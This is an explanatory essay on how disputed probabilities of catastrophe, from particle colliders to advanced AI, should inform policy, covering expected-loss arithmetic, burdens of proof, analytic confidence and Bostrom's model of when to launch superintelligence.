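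Like the tournament participants, forecasting systems have been poor at predicting the progress of AI itself. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. Some experts think these misses are one correlated error that any good forecaster might make. Others suspect that starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly works badly for AI.

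When researchers told a system to assume that AI would advance quickly, it raised all its AI-related estimates without working out the consequences. AI systems tested about a year earlier were also much worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. An estimate of AI risk depends on several such questions, including how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI if someone builds it.

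## Whether disputed probabilities should guide decisions

An official may have to decide whether to allow a dangerous experiment or a new AI system long before anyone can test the forecasts about it. Even people who agree on what a probability of catastrophe means and how large it is can disagree about whether the official should act on it.

### Multiplying the probability by the loss

A standard approach is to multiply the probability of each outcome by its cost and compare the totals. Kent used it to criticise the safety case for the Brookhaven collider. About 6 billion people were alive at the time, so Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 in 100 million on the risk of destroying the Earth allows up to

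6 billion × 2/100 million = 120 expected deaths

The most cautious bound from the Moon's survival, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, but Kent thinks that anyone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high.

Most people ignore a 2 in 100 million risk to themselves, which is roughly an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply such a figure by the world's population. Kent defends the multiplication by assuming that losing 120 lives is at least 120 times as bad as losing one, and that a gamble with people's lives is at least as bad as its average result. On these assumptions, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people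 for certain, and Kent is confident that no government would have approved a collider certain to do that.

To find an acceptable risk, he looked at British rules for radioactive waste. The regulator expected operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million per year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. With five deaths per accident, that is 5 in a million expected deaths a year. A disaster that kills 6 billion people gives the same expected number at a probability of

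(5 × 10⁻⁶)/(6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

or one in a million billion. The limit is stricter still if future lives count as much as present ones. Kent supposes that 10 billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number alive at once, and lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² per year.

### Would this forbid almost everything?

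It is hard to see how anyone could show that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵. With the error rates in Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's example, doing so would take four completely independent safety arguments, and the Brookhaven physicists did not have even two.

Critics told Kent that his standard was "impossibly Utopian" and would stop many activities besides colliders. He replied that nobody had shown which ones, and that he would reconsider the standard if people found it impossible to apply consistently. He also argued that more theoretical work and some cautious early experiments could have lowered the Brookhaven bounds a great deal. That is a good reason to do the extra work, but it leaves open what an official should do if the bound is still too high afterwards.

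Some people involved in collider policy suggested comparing a collider's risk with the risk of human extinction from a large asteroid impact, which might be about one in a billion per year. By this test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one. Kent points out that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more die naturally.

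A better answer to the worry that tiny risks would forbid everything is to count tiny chances of benefit as well. Kent accepts that collider research might lead to a discovery that saves a huge number of lives. Nobody can tell whether the chance of that is greater or smaller than 10⁻¹⁵, so multiplying such small probabilities by the lives at stake supports neither a ban nor approval. The same reply works against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that even a minute probability of it seems to justify paying. For all the victim knows, paying is just as likely as refusing to cause the harm.

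That reply is much weaker when the probability is 1% or 10% and the evidence points mostly one way.

### Who has to prove their case

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before people take it seriously. His main example is the Space Shuttle Challenger. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for the booster rockets, argued for hours that it would be too cold to launch safely. Their managers at first agreed and recommended a delay, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. The launch went ahead, and all seven crew members died.

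The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, and Price thinks it would be equally wrong to wait for objective probabilities of an AI catastrophe. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. Since wrongly dismissing the danger could lead to eight billion deaths, he puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it. He doesn't think this leads to Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities that leading AI researchers give are far from tiny.

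The Challenger engineers had stronger grounds for their warning than anyone has for a warning about AI, because they had designed the part and had data on it. Price acknowledges the difference in expertise. Their warning also proved correct, and a fair test of his principle would include warnings that led to expensive, unnecessary delays. Postponing a launch until a warmer day is also a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a technology for years.

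In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, the companies and their users would lose the benefits of open release to prevent a danger that they might reasonably doubt. People who cite a high probability to justify such a restriction should therefore have to defend that estimate, including against the suspicion that it is inflated.

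Price's examples show why both sides can appeal to the harm mistakes can cause. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price treats a warning about AI like a patient with chest pain, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat a restriction on AI more like a conviction. These views are compatible when officials can investigate a warning without restricting anyone, but they conflict when a restriction would have to start before the investigation is finished.

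### Policies for a range of risks

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the same institute, argues that trying to stop AI from spreading is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defences across society.

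Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost £10,000 billion. A restriction on AI costs £100 billion and halves the risk. Better computer security costs £10 billion, prevents £15 billion of ordinary crime and cuts the risk by a tenth. The table gives the expected net benefit of each policy in billions of pounds.

| Probability of catastrophe | Restriction | Better security |
|---|---|---|
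| 0 | −100 | +5 |
| 0.1% | −95 | +6 |
| 10% | +400 | +105 |

Better security is worth having at every probability in the table, so people who disagree about the probability can agree to pay for it. But if the government can choose only one policy, restriction is better than improving security at any probability above about 2.6%.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high. This seems right to me, because uncertainty about the probability is as much a reason to doubt the case against restriction as the case for it.

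Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and can't learn this from an overall probability of catastrophe. If the restriction in the example pushed development towards less careful companies and so cut the risk by only a twentieth, it would lose £50 billion even if the probability of catastrophe were 10%.

### Equal probabilities, different confidence

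Two estimates of 10% can justify different decisions. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) distinguishes three things people mean by confidence in a probability: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate is likely to change with further study.

In classical decision theory, only the probability matters for a choice that someone has to make immediately. The chance of learning more matters if she can wait. Take the laboratory director who can spend £5 million to prevent an accident that would cost £100 million, and whose credence in the accident is 10%. If she can't learn anything more, she should pay. But suppose an inspection costing £500,000 would tell her whether the evidence supports 1%, which she thinks 80% likely, or 46%. She would then buy the system only in the second case, and her expected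 cost would be

£0.5m + 0.8 × £1m + 0.2 × £5m = £2.3 million

This is less than half the cost of buying the system straight away, provided that no accident happens during the inspection.

Friedman and Zeckhauser use two decisions by American presidents to show the same thing. In 2007 analysts were almost certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but they expected it to take years to produce material for a bomb. President Bush could keep watching it at little risk, and he decided not to attack. Analysts were less certain that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's search team put the probability at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. President Obama first asked for more information, but by spring 2011 the analysts had run out of practical ways to get it, and bin Laden might have left if Obama had waited. Obama then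 ordered a raid on the compound.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also gave 223 national security officials imaginary decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue, and varied what the analysts said about their confidence. Officials were more willing to delay when the analysts disagreed, even if further study was unlikely to change the estimate. In that case, they rated their willingness to delay at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.3 when the analysts agreed. This is understandable in someone who has to defend a decision in public, but delay is dangerous if the risk grows in the meantime.

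Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AI risk do badly on two of the three measures, because the evidence is poor and reasonable opinions vary widely. The third measure is more useful for deciding when to act. If research could soon show whether a danger is real, as they believe it might for misaligned AI, the research is worthwhile at almost any starting probability. But it justifies postponing other action only if that action would still work later.

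### Trying every probability from 1% to 99%

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people alive today should wait before launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He does this for probabilities from 1% to 99% that superintelligence would kill everyone, without trying to settle which is right.

He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone instead, launching increases life expectancy when

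(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Safety research can reduce the risk, but people die while they wait for it. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when it reduces the risk by more than the chance of dying that year (2.5%) times the chance that a launch would succeed. Suppose research cuts the risk by a hundredth of its value each year. If the risk is 50%, a year's wait reduces it by 0.5 percentage points, which is less than the 1.25 points needed to justify waiting, so people should launch at once. If the risk is 80%, the wait reduces it by 0.8 points and only 0.5 are needed, so they should wait.

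The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the second row, people are assumed to value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, while in the other rows they value all years equally.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Starts at 1% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
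| 1%, later years count less | none | none | 29.1 years | 75.8 years | 97.0 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | none | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

If safety research halves the risk every year, someone who puts the initial risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 99% would launch only 2.3 years apart. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year and later years count less, the first would launch immediately and the second would wait almost a century. Finding out how quickly safety research reduces the risk could therefore settle more of this disagreement than a better estimate of the initial risk. But the initial risk still matters, because someone who puts it at 1% would launch immediately in every case considered.

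Bostrom also considers a version in which nobody knows the starting risk and tests give some information about it. The best plan is then to launch sooner if the tests keep going well and later if they don't.

Bostrom's results depend heavily on whose lives count. He considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. If future lives counted as much as Kent suggests, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a very long wait. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and when he allows for this, the waiting times generally increase. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy, partly because a badly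 designed pause could drive the work underground or to less cooperative countries.

### Limits on probability and limits on capability

The British rules for radioactive waste set a limit on probability. AI developers such as OpenAI have mostly based their safety rules on capability instead. These rules call for stronger safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a specified level of some dangerous ability. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough sign of its capability.

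People can agree that a model has passed a test without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, which helps when estimates differ a hundredfold. But whoever sets the test's limit still has to judge how dangerous the tested ability is. Suppose a test shows that a model can break into well-defended computer systems. Someone who thinks releasing it has a one in a million chance of leading to catastrophe may be satisfied with monitoring its users, while someone who puts the chance at one in 100 will want the developer not to release it.

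*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable and have discarded the safety thresholds of the nuclear era. Kent made the same complaint about collider laboratories, which chose the scientists who assessed the danger and let them apply their own standards. He wanted people to agree on acceptable limits well before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to include experts with no stake in whether it went ahead.
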